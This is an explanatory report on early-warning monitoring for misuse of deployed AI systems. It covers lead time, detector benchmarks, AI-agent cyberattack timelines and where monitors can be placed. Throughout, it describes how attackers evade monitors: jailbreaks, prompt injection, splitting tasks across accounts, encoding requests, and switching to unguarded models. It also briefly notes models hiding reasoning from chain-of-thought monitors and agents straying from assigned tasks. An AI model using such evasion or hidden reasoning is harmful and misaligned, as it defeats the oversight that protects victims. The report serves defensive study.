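# Early-warning monitoring for misuse of deployed AI systems: where to detect it and how much time detection buys

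## What early-warning monitoring is and how lead time is measured

Early-warning monitoring for misuse means watching how people use an AI model after its release, to notice an attempt to cause harm while someone can still stop it. Providers do most of this monitoring. They are the companies that run a model and serve it to users, either through an app such as a chatbot or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests to the model. Misuse is when a person or group uses the model to cause harm that the provider's rules forbid, such as running a fraud or breaking into a company's network. A monitor is any automated or human process that examines use of the model and can raise an alarm.

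Early-warning monitoring depends on requests passing through the provider's machines. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models are harder to monitor and that nobody can recall the weights after release.

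### The path of a request

A person or program sends a request from an account as text, an image or a file. The provider's servers combine it with the earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions, then pass everything to the model, which produces an output. In a chatbot, the output is a reply on a screen. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, and its output at each step may instead be a tool call, which is an instruction to run code, open a web page or send an email. The system adds the tool's result to the conversation and runs the model again. One sentence from a user can lead to dozens of actions, and some of what the model reads along the way comes from web pages and emails written by third parties.

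The first safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which often fails against a determined user. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Bengio and colleagues mention a public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful jailbreaks of leading models. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call refusal training brittle and treat the external monitor as a second layer, separate from the model.

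Monitoring catches misuse that refusals miss, and it also helps the provider respond after a refusal. A refusal ends one exchange, but the user can still rephrase or start a new conversation with a smaller piece of the task. A monitor can record the refusal, compare it with other activity and pass the case to a person. The provider can then block a reply, restrict a tool or end the user's access.

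Monitors also run at different speeds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes filters and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged interactions, and offline monitors that periodically review aggregated logs. The slower monitors can use more computation per case and may find failures that the fast ones cannot, but their alarms come later.

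### Other things that go by the same name

"Early warning" and "monitoring" both have other uses in AI safety. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A worrying result is an early warning about the model itself, before it has any users. It can trigger action under a risk threshold, the level of expected harm above which a provider says it will not keep a model deployed unchanged. A misuse monitor instead has an alarm threshold, the score at which a single request, conversation or account sets off an alarm.

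Engineers also watch deployed models for drift, a decline in a model's performance as its inputs become less like its training data. Drift monitoring can miss misuse because a model can perform well while being misused, for example to write phishing emails.

The field closest to misuse monitoring is the detection of models that act against their own developer or escape human control. *AI control*, the research field that studies models acting against their developer, uses many of the same tools, such as a second model that scores transcripts for suspicion. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) covers the use of open sources, such as network traffic and public code repositories, to find AI systems operating outside human control. In misuse monitoring the suspect is a user, so the provider can close the account and treat the model's refusals as evidence of what the user wanted. Closing an account achieves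 little if the suspect is the model, and the model's apparent good behaviour may be deceptive.

Prompt injection falls between these categories. An outsider plants an instruction in a web page or email, and an agent working for an innocent user carries it out. The outsider is misusing the model, but the account holder is a victim. Pramod and colleagues include such attacks in their misuse benchmark and propose that monitors judge the agent's actions regardless of where the instruction came from.

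### The clock

An alarm is early or late only relative to other events. Six moments matter, and the days in the right-hand column come from an invented example.

| Moment | Meaning | Day (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | The attacker takes the first step | 1 |
| First visible sign | A monitor could, in principle, notice something | 5 |
| Alarm | A monitor does notice and raises the case | 12 |
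| Confirmation | A reviewer concludes that the misuse is real | 13 |
| Countermeasure in effect | The provider's action starts to hinder the attacker | 15 |
| Harm | The damage occurs if nobody has acted | 40 |

Three quantities follow:

- Lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm that would follow if nobody acted: 40 − 12 = 28 days.
- Response time is the time from the alarm to the countermeasure taking effect: 15 − 12 = 3 days.
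- Time margin is lead time minus response time: 28 − 3 = 25 days.

An alarm is early enough only if its margin is positive. If the harm had been due on day 14, the same alarm would have had a lead time of two days and a margin of minus one day, so it would have come before the harm but too late to prevent it.

The margin equals the date of the harm minus the date of the countermeasure, so the date of the alarm cancels out. A day saved in detection therefore adds as much to the margin as a day saved in review. In the example, a perfect monitor would have raised its alarm on day 5 and gained at most seven days. No monitor could have raised an alarm in the first four days because the attacker had left nothing to find.

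Two of the six dates are hard to establish. Investigators usually recognise the first visible sign in hindsight, and its date depends on where the provider was looking. If the countermeasure works, the harm never happens, so someone has to estimate its date from how far the attacker had got and how long the remaining steps would have taken. Lead times for prevented attacks are therefore estimates, and a provider that wants its monitoring to look good has some room to choose longer ones.

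A positive margin also assumes that the countermeasure works. Closing an account on day 15 helps if the attacker still needs the model for the remaining steps, but helps much less if the attacker got the useful answers on day 10 and saved them.

### Harm that comes in instalments

Measuring lead time assumes a single moment of harm, which many attacks don't have. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. If several such intrusions succeed on different days, whoever measures lead time must choose which date to count as the date of harm.

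Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief takes data from twenty organisations, one a day from day 10 to day 29. The alarm comes on day 12 and the countermeasure takes effect at the start of day 15, so five organisations lose their data and fifteen do not. The lead time is minus two days if measured to the first victim, which makes the monitor look like a failure, and seventeen days if measured to the last, which makes it look excellent. Neither figure shows how many thefts were prevented.

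The useful measure is the share of harm avoided, which is the harm that would have occurred after the countermeasure took effect divided by the harm the whole attack would have caused. In the example, it is 15/20, or 75 per cent. A response one week slower would have reduced it to 40 per cent. The measure therefore shows how much harm a delay adds, which a single lead time cannot show for an attack of this kind.

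Counting victims is a simplification, because some victims lose more than others. If the organisation robbed on day 11 held half of all the records and the other nineteen held equal parts of the rest, the countermeasure on day 15 saved only about 39 per cent of the records. The underlying difficulty, which Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems, is that the field has no agreed rule for when an incident begins and ends, or for how to count harm that one model spreads over many people.

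### Recall, false positives and time to detect

Research on monitors mostly reports recall and the false positive rate, neither of which measures how early a monitor detects misuse. Recall is the share of misuse that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless use that it flags. The burden a given false positive rate puts on reviewers depends on the base rate, which is the share of all use that is misuse.

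Recall doesn't measure how early a monitor catches an attack, because one flag anywhere in the attack usually counts as success. Brown and colleagues, who study attacks spread over several accounts, count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any harmful request in it, even if it is the last one. They therefore also report time to detect, which is the number of turns the attacker takes before the first alarm. The score is zero if the monitor denies the first harmful turn, and the full length of the campaign if the monitor misses it.

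Computer security has long used mean time to detection, an average over attacks, but this average is misleading if it leaves out missed attacks. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors on 210 multi-turn jailbreak conversations mixed with 800 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard had the fastest average, at 3.12 turns, but its recall was 0.36. The team's own detector averaged 4.24 turns with a recall of 0.83. The team works for Highflame, which sells that detector, so the comparison deserves some caution. Qwen3Guard's average seems to be fast because it catches only the obvious cases, as the paper suggests.

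Applying Brown and colleagues' rule for missed conversations to these figures reverses the order. If every missed conversation counts as seven turns, the median length in the test, Qwen3Guard's average rises to about 5.6 turns and DeepContext's to about 4.7. This calculation is rough because the missed conversations may have been longer or shorter than the median.

Even when measured carefully, time to detect runs from the start of an attack to the alarm, while lead time runs from the alarm to the harm. An alarm at the tenth turn leaves almost no time to respond if the harm comes at the eleventh, but plenty if it comes at the two-hundredth. Two benchmarks from 2026 mark the relevant point in each transcript and score alarms against it.

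In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) study coding agents that stray from their assigned task. This is model misbehaviour rather than misuse, but the same measures apply to both. They measure the fraction of a detector's successful detections that came within three steps after the agent's first forbidden action. They also compute the share of the agent's later activity, counted in units of text, that a timely alarm would have prevented, which is similar to the share of harm avoided. One detector built from 847 fixed patterns had a recall of 86 per cent, but only 23 per cent of its detections fell within the three-step window, compared with 24 per cent for alarms raised at random moments. More than three-quarters of its alarms went off while the agent was still doing legitimate work, so recognising the violation contributed little to its high recall.

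Pramod and colleagues apply a similar idea to misuse by users. Their harm window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would raise recall but come too late to prevent the harm. They also tested monitors on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. With false positives held to 10 per cent, most of their monitors flagged between 78 and 96 per cent of the harmful transcripts, but raised the first flag inside the window in only 14 to 50 per cent.

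Nearly all of that shortfall came from flags raised before the window opened, and it is debatable how much of a failure this is. The attacker in these transcripts intends harm from the first message, so an alarm during the preparations has a longer lead time than one inside the window. But the team found that early flags often fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and one of the 21 it inspected had nothing harmful before it. Such an alarm gives a reviewer little to confirm, and an unconfirmed alarm may sit in a queue while the attack continues. The exact proportions deserve little weight because one language model wrote all the agents' messages, and two models that independently marked where the harm began in 40 transcripts chose the same message in 67.5 per cent of them.

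These studies all count turns, steps or messages, which don't convert into days at a fixed rate. An agent can get through fifty steps in minutes, while a person may spread ten questions over a month of laboratory work. The attacker's progress at the time of the alarm is often more informative than the count. Brown and colleagues found that when an attack was split up within a single conversation, a standard monitor caught it, on average, while the attacker was still gaining access to the target. When the attack was split across separate accounts, the attacker could complete essentially the whole break-in before being detected.

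## How the steps of an attack set the time available

An attack path is the series of steps that leads from an intention to the harm. Some steps pass through the provider's service, while others happen where the provider cannot see them, such as in a laboratory, on a victim's network or on another company's model. The lead time is how long the remaining steps take after an alarm goes off.

An attack has a point of no return, after which stopping the user no longer prevents the harm. Where that point falls depends on the countermeasure. Closing an account stops working once the attacker has the last answer they need from the model. A warning to the victim of a break-in can work until the data leaves the network, and the police may be able to act until the final day. An alarm with a month of lead time can therefore still come too late for the provider to prevent the harm by acting on its own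 service.

### A slow path and a fast one

A novice's attempt to cause large-scale biological harm may take weeks or months because much of the work is physical. The table divides such an attempt into four broad stages, with invented dates.

| Stage | Weeks (invented) | What the provider may see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and planning | 1–3 | Questions that resemble a student's |
| Obtaining materials and equipment | 4–8 | Little or nothing |
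| Laboratory work | 9–18 | Occasional questions when something fails |
| Final preparation and release | 19–22 | Nothing |

An alarm at the end of week 3 comes 19 weeks before the harm, which occurs at the end of week 22. If the attacker asks the last useful question at the end of week 18, closing the account could still matter for 15 of those weeks. An alarm at the end of week 17 comes five weeks before the harm, but the attacker needs the model for only one of them. A provider that takes ten days to review the case would therefore close the account too late. It could still call the authorities, who would have about three and a half weeks to act before the harm.

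An account that goes quiet in week 4 because its owner is buying equipment looks the same as one whose owner has lost interest.

In a cyberattack, the attacker looks for targets and weaknesses, gets into a system, explores it and gains wider permissions, and finally steals or damages something. AI agents can now run through these stages in hours. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns ARTEX, a penetration-testing program that an anonymous developer published in July. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. An ARTEX operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

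Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives Microsoft's timings for two attacks. In one, Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. In the other, an agent went from searching public code for leaked credentials to stealing data from a cloud store in five minutes. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* covers Google's study of a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's activity. Google found that the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case.

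These figures cover different parts of an attack. The three-hour measurement ends before any theft, and Google's starts only once the attacker is inside. None of them includes the time the attackers spent choosing a goal and setting up the software, which may have been days. They are also the striking figures that security companies choose to publish. The security vendor Sygnia investigated a slower attack, in which a lone attacker used AI to break into a company's cloud systems for extortion. It took 72 hours, and Sygnia estimates that it would have taken weeks without AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*.

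Attacks were already fast before AI agents. ITPro's *Cyber attacks in the cloud take less than ten minutes to launch* describes earlier research by the security company Sysdig, which found that targeted attackers needed less than ten minutes on average between finding a working credential and launching an attack. Sysdig attributed this speed to ordinary automation. Agents can also change their plan when a step fails, so fewer attacks have to wait for a person to intervene.

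The hypothetical provider in the previous section needed three days to go from alarm to countermeasure. If an attacker gained privileged access in three hours, that provider would act at least 69 hours after that, even if the alarm went off at the first step.

### Agents that need no operator

In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence team had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The team's next quarterly report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was published on 16 November with a subtitle stating that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

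The threshold was a program named exploit_agent, which the analysts found on an exposed server. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch to find the flaw that the patch repaired. It then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and runs it. It does all of this without human involvement.

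This is one server, and a comment in its configuration file described the work as a pilot. Breaking in is also only part of an intrusion. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. In at least one large ARTEX campaign that autumn, a person still steered the agents at key decision points, the security company CrowdStrike said in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

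Even so, exploit_agent changes when an attack begins. An attacker who works this way needn't study a particular victim for weeks, but can start when a patch is published and target anyone who has not yet installed it. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes an example from the same Google report, in which a campaign that probably used a language model was under way against hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut print servers became known. A provider whose model does the comparing and drafting might see the work, but security researchers compare patches too. Once the exploit runs, the lead time to the first break-in may be minutes.

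Google's analysts say that attackers who use these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", because the tools generate heavy traffic and leave recognisable traces in code. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same view, and both expect the tools to become harder to detect. However, most of these signs appear in the victim's logs, where an alarm gives little warning. The FBI warned on 13 November that ARTEX may well set off alerts but moves so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

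A provider with human reviewers usually has too little time to stop the first theft, but it may still be able to protect later victims. The attackers in the campaign that CrowdStrike described targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. If they had spread their targets evenly over the 11 days and depended on a single provider, a countermeasure at the end of the third day would have spared about 73 per cent of the targets.

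The other opportunity comes while the attacker is still building the tool, before there is a victim. Google's September report describes a Chinese espionage group that used Google's Gemini model to design an automated framework for breaking into systems. The group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Nobody knows when the first attack would have come, but it was probably further off than the minutes or hours that remain when an alarm is raised during an intrusion.

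### Where on the path attackers use a model

How much of this preparation a provider sees depends on what attackers ask a model to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped under 14 broader purposes called tactics. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

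Most of these accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the accounts, 560 (67.3 per cent) used it to develop malware, and 64.7 per cent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Lateral movement, gaining wider permissions, removing stolen data and doing damage together made up 8.7 per cent of all recorded actions.

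Over the year, attackers' use of Claude shifted slightly towards the later stages of an attack. From the first half to the second, its use to list the accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) takes this as a sign that attackers are applying AI deeper in the attack. The longer study calls the shift subtle, which seems the better description.

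Risk scores changed much more. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement, so a shift towards work inside networks raises scores partly because of how the score is defined.

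A rise of this kind would shorten the average warning that monitoring gives, even if the monitors were as good as before, because more of attackers' model use would come at the later stages of an attack. An attacker who asks for malware has yet to use it, but one who asks for help with a network they have already entered may be hours from the theft.

The study's most debatable claim is about orchestration, which means setting up a model to carry out many steps in sequence by itself. The espionage campaign against thirty targets that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 got the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because the attackers had connected Claude to penetration-testing tools and let it choose and execute most of the steps, with human input at a few key moments. Anthropic concludes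 that this surrounding software, or scaffolding, will remain a sign of high risk after the individual techniques have become common.

That may be right, and it would be useful for early warning, because an attacker has to build the scaffolding before the attack. But the data can't really test it. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so the 13,873 coded actions don't show how often low-risk accounts did it too. The argument relies heavily on one campaign. Many harmless developers also connect models to tools and let them work alone on long tasks, and the study doesn't compare the banned accounts with ordinary ones.

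The sample also has a wider selection problem: the 832 accounts include only attackers Anthropic caught, and only those whose techniques investigators had enough detail to map. If Anthropic's monitors recognise malware more easily than a question about network accounts, the sample will contain too much malware development. Bans may also affect the results. If Anthropic closes an account while its owner is writing malware, the owner can't later use it to ask for help with lateral movement, so the low figure of 6.5 per cent may partly reflect successful early detection. Because the study counts techniques and not days, it doesn't show how long these accounts had been active before the ban or how much harm was still to come.

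### Whether preparation is the best moment to detect

Most recorded misuse happens during preparation, and catching an attacker then leaves the most time to respond, but preparation also looks the most like ordinary work. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques, such as disguising code and building tools, were about as frequent among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest-risk ones. That comparison covered only banned users, so distinguishing attackers from security staff who write attack code to test their own defences is probably harder still.

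Sorting attackers from legitimate users also takes time, especially when their activity looks alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 accounts do work that could serve either attack or defence, and that 20 of them belong to attackers. If reviewers can clear 200 cases a day, the list takes them 100 days, and the average attacker waits about 50 days for a decision. If the alarm came 30 days before the harm, reviewers would reach most of these attackers too late to prevent it. Now suppose that 40 accounts show signs of activity inside someone else's network, and that ten of them belong to attackers. Reviewers can finish that list in a morning, though even that may be too slow for a fast intrusion.

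The claim therefore holds for only some preparation. A request to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, has few innocent explanations, so a provider can block it at once. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now does this on its most capable models. For work that attackers and defenders share, defensive practitioners can keep their access through the company's verification programme. The provider then doesn't have to prove misuse at an early stage, but the programme causes honest users some inconvenience and carries some risk that attackers will pass as defenders. Where neither approach fits, the early sign justifies watching the account more closely, but gives little reason to ban it.

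That last option assumes that the attacker will keep using the model. Some attackers need it only once or twice, and others carry out the decisive steps elsewhere.

### Paths with one or two requests

The number of requests a user makes is a poor guide to how much a monitor can see. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated an attacker who had planned, built and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes the prompt as simple and the instructions as ready-made playbooks. A monitor that examined only what the user typed would have had very little evidence. But the agents managed the scanning for weaknesses, fixed faults and switched network addresses to keep going. If a provider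 hosts the model behind such agents, their requests pass through its servers, and a monitor gets many chances to notice them.

When an attack takes only a single request and a text answer, the monitor has one chance to catch it. Closing the account may be too late within seconds of the first visible sign. To keep the answer from the attacker, the monitor has to finish before the provider releases the text, so it works as a gate and gives no warning in the usual sense. It must also decide on little evidence, because a fraudster may need only one polite payment reminder, which thousands of honest businesses also request.

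If the gate fails, a slower review may still find the exchange, but closing the account then does little unless the attacker needs to come back. The lead time can still be long. In the invented biological path, a person who got one missing piece of a plan in week 3 would have 19 weeks of work ahead. Only people who can act outside the service, such as the police, can use that time, and only if the provider's records help them identify the user.

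### Steps that never touch the provider

In other cases the provider sees some preparation, or nothing, while the decisive steps happen outside the systems it controls. Laboratory work is one example, but cyberattackers can also run the steps that need a model on one the provider doesn't control. ARTEX contains no model of its own and can connect to many. When the FBI analysed installations that attackers controlled, it found mostly Chinese models, with DeepSeek's Flash family the most common. The FBI explained that these models are capable and cheap, and showed no observable guardrails when attackers presented their requests as penetration testing. The group behind the 200-organisation campaign also mainly used DeepSeek, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Even perfect monitoring by Anthropic or OpenAI could not have detected the steps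 run on DeepSeek.

DeepSeek is a provider when it serves the model from its own machines, and there was a lot of activity for it to observe. CrowdStrike estimated that the planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens (the small units of text that models process) in a single intrusion. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such record with any provider. Citing Google's September findings, ynet's *גוגל* reports that a Chinese espionage group installed open models in cloud systems it had broken into, which let it use its victims' computing power and avoid the monitoring on commercial services.

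These alternatives limit the value of an early alarm. Closing an account delays the attacker only until they replace the model. A novice who depends on one unusually capable model could be delayed for a long time or might give up. An ARTEX user may only need to change a setting, since the program's documentation suggests that it works with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. The other Chinese group in Google's September report was already switching between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, so each of the three companies could have seen only part of its work.

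Stolen access creates a less obvious blind spot, because the provider sees every request but under the name of an innocent customer. Attackers break into companies' cloud systems, use the models those companies pay for and resell the access through underground shops, which route buyers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials. In one of Mandiant's cases, a botnet made millions of model calls in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials. The provider may lack linkage, the ability to tell that separate requests or accounts belong to one actor or task. Cutting off the account also cuts off the victim, while the buyers may continue through another account in the pool.

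Another party on the attack's path may be able to see much of an attack that the AI provider largely misses. Storm-0940's password guessing against Microsoft 365 produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. Microsoft could count them because it runs the service under attack, regardless of which company's model was directing the agents.

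## Where monitors can be placed and how to choose among the places

An AI provider has its own observation points, or places where a monitor can detect part of an attack path. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists five for AI systems in general: the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and its outputs. Misuse also leaves traces elsewhere, because the user has an account, usually pays for it and often has a victim.

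| Observation point | What it shows | When | What an alarm can still stop | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and identity | Name, contact details, links to banned accounts | Before the first request | All use through that account | Provider or reseller | Stolen identities, first-time attackers |
| Payment and access patterns | Cards, network addresses, volume and hours of use | From the first login | Later requests | Provider, payment firms | The purpose of the requests |
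| Inputs | The request and any files | Before the model answers | The answer | Provider or app | Disguised requests, tasks split into pieces |
| Activations | The model's internal state | While the model works | The rest of the answer | Whoever runs the model | Facts the user has kept from the model |
| Written reasoning | The model's intermediate steps | Before the answer or action | The answer or action | Whoever runs the model | Reasoning the model leaves out or misstates |
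| Outputs | Text, code or images | Before or during delivery | Delivery, if the provider holds it back | Provider or app | Answers that are harmful only in combination |
| Tool calls | Commands and their results | Before or after each action | The action, if the check comes first | Whoever runs the tools, and partly the provider | Steps that people or other software carry out |
| Stored logs | Activity over days or months | Minutes to months later | Later steps, related accounts | Provider or business customer | Anything nobody kept |
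| Cloud and hardware | Computing load, billing, network traffic | While the machines run | Use of rented machines | Cloud company | Content and purpose |
| Resellers and downstream apps | The end user and the app's normal use | Before the request reaches the provider | That user's access | Reseller or app developer | The same user's activity in other apps |
| Victims, security firms, public sources | Break-ins, fraud attempts, published material | Usually once the attack reaches a target | Remaining harm, later victims | Many separate organisations | Preparation, harm that nobody reports |

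The "when" column refers to timing within the handling of a single request. It doesn't show lead time, which depends on the attack step the request supports.

### Accounts and access patterns

A check at sign-up gives the provider the longest possible lead time but the least evidence for judging a customer. It can recognise someone the provider has banned before, but a first-time attacker looks like any other new customer. Identity checks may help more after another monitor has raised an alarm and the police need to identify the user.

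Access patterns can reveal misuse without anyone reading the requests. They are suited to detecting attacks that need a high volume of requests, such as a botnet running on stolen credentials. The one Mandiant investigated is an example of this kind of botnet, which causes a sudden jump in volume. Access patterns do little to detect a novice who spreads ten questions over a month, even if all ten are about a weapon, because so few requests don't cause a jump.

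Resellers and app developers can sometimes interpret a request better than the model's provider, the company that runs it. For example, a chemistry question that would be ordinary in a general chatbot is odd in a hotel-booking assistant. The developer also knows which end user sent the request, whereas the provider may receive thousands of people's requests under one business account. Unless the developer passes on an identifier for each end user, the provider can't block an attacker without blocking the whole app.

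### While the model is working

An input is the earliest evidence of what a user wants, but it is often ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for biological threats, where the answer could help with education, defence or an attack. The output shows what the user received, including whether the model refused, in which case the request did no direct harm. Dangerous detail drawn out by an innocent-looking question is visible only in the output.

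That extra information arrives later. Many chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, so a monitor that waits for the full text may raise its alarm after the user has read most of it. To prevent this, the provider must either delay the reply or check it in pieces.

Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, although filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. One trick is to write the request in Morse code, or in a language that was rare in the model's training data. The model may then reply in the same form. Many current models resist these tricks, but input and output filters can share a weakness, and the second filter adds no protection if neither can read the code or language used.

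Activations are the numbers a model computes internally between input and output. A monitor can learn which patterns accompany harmful requests. In principle this helps with disguised text, because a model must decode a coded question to answer it. Such monitors can be efficient at detecting deception by a model, according to Bengio and colleagues, but current methods lack robustness and reliability. They can also miss the overall goal when a user splits a task into harmless pieces and gives each piece to a fresh conversation, because the model may never receive enough information to represent that goal.

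Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can show how the model has interpreted a request, for instance as one stage of a break-in, before it produces any code. However, models don't always write down the considerations that drive their answers, and training can make this worse. Bengio and colleagues warn that if a developer gives a model feedback based on its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide suspicious steps and still produce the harmful output. A provider that wants to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring therefore has reason to keep the monitor's scores out of the model's training.

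Misuse raises a different problem from deception by the model, because the user may have misled the model. If a user falsely claims to have the owner's permission to test a network, and the model treats the claim as true, its reasoning will describe an authorised test without any attempt to deceive. A monitor that relies on the model's account of the situation will also treat the test as authorised.

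### Tool calls

A tool call is usually better evidence of misuse than a conversation. Someone may discuss network scanning for many reasons, but a command that scans a particular company's machines is already an action, and the monitor can compare the target with the systems the user has permission to scan. The monitor has to check the command before it runs to be able to stop it, because a later check can stop only the actions that follow.

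How much the provider can observe depends on where the tools run. *Signals in the Noise* compares several arrangements in the context of rogue AI systems, but the records are in the same places for misuse.

When a company runs an agent in its own cloud, the model's provider can log each call to the model, and the company's own records show what the tools did. When a software vendor builds an agent into a product, the vendor can see activity across all its clients, and each client gets a filtered view of its own activity. When a coding agent runs on a user's computer but relies on a provider's model for its reasoning, the files and screenshots are stored on the user's side. The provider sees the model's instructions and whatever results the user's software sends back. An attacker who controls that computer could alter the results, for example to make a stranger's server look like a test machine.

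Some safeguards for agents lose their value when the user is the suspect. Recording software deep in the operating system can resist tampering by the agent, but the computer's owner can switch it off. Some developers ask users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. This protects an innocent user whose agent has read a planted instruction, but a user who intends misuse will approve the plan.

### Logs, infrastructure and outsiders

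Stored logs let a monitor compare requests made days apart and, if accounts can be linked well enough, requests from different accounts. If a victim reports a piece of malicious code, the provider can also search the logs for the account used to generate it, and may find other accounts that asked for something similar but haven't used it yet. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* notes that such records can also reveal near misses.

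All this depends on having records, and *Signals in the Noise* notes that some model providers let business customers disable the logging of inputs and outputs entirely. Customers may have good reasons to do so, such as protecting medical or legal files. For accounts without logs, a provider must rely much more on checks made while each request is being processed.

Cloud companies can observe how much computing power a customer uses, and some hardware can verify which programs are running and for whom, but neither shows what a user intends. One security director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that monitoring traffic to AI companies' servers is the most reliable way today to find rogue AI agents. Such traffic is a weaker sign of misuse, since developers everywhere generate it. Monitoring it could still help a victim, because a database server that contacts an AI company for the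 first time warrants investigation.

Outside detectors often work on material that has already been made. Some AI-generated images and recordings carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that can link them to the system that made them, but people can remove or forge it. Security teams also tend to recognise attacks that resemble earlier ones. *Signals in the Noise* quotes an engineer who said of years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that", and that signatures written by people for known threats had worked better. This is only one engineer's experience, but it suggests caution about relying on outsiders to notice a new kind of attack.

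### Placement as a formal problem

No provider can examine everything with equal care, so each has to choose where to look most closely. Computer security formalizes this choice with attack graphs. An attack graph represents a network as a set of states, such as "the attacker controls the web server", joined by the actions that lead from one to another. The attacker starts outside the network and tries to reach a goal, while the defender tries to place a limited number of sensors where they will catch the attacker before that happens.

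In simplified form, the defender chooses a set of places C, with at most k sensors, to achieve

maximum over C of [ minimum over paths p of D(p, C) ],

where D(p, C) is the probability that at least one sensor on path p raises an alarm before the goal. The minimum appears because the attacker is assumed to pick the path with the lowest risk of detection. If sensor i misses with probability mᵢ and the misses are independent, D(p, C) equals one minus the product of the mᵢ along the path. Two sensors that each miss 30 per cent of the time catch 91 per cent of attackers who pass both. If another path has no sensor, the attacker takes that one and the whole placement scores zero.

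*Synthesis of Proactive Sensor Placement In Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2022) solves a richer version of the placement problem for a small example network with a workstation, a web server and a database server. The network switched at random between two configurations, which could disrupt an attack under way. Attackers could observe ordinary intrusion detectors and plan around them, but could not observe stealthy sensors, such as a repaired flaw that still looks open and raises an alarm when someone tries to exploit it.

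With one ordinary detector in each configuration, the attacker always gained full control of the database server, even if the detector never missed, because the attacker could take another action that the detector did not cover. With two detectors that each missed 30 per cent of the time, the attacker succeeded in 20.5 per cent of cases. Replacing one of the two with a stealthy sensor lowered this to 16.7 per cent, partly because Li and colleagues assumed that the stealthy sensor never missed.

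Secrecy helps a provider too, but the advantage fades over time. When a provider blocks a reply, the attacker learns that something in the last message caused the block and can try again from a new account. Li and colleagues modelled a single encounter and left attackers who learn from earlier encounters to future work.

The model also assumes that an attack ends the moment a sensor detects it, so an alarm on the last step is as good as one on the first.

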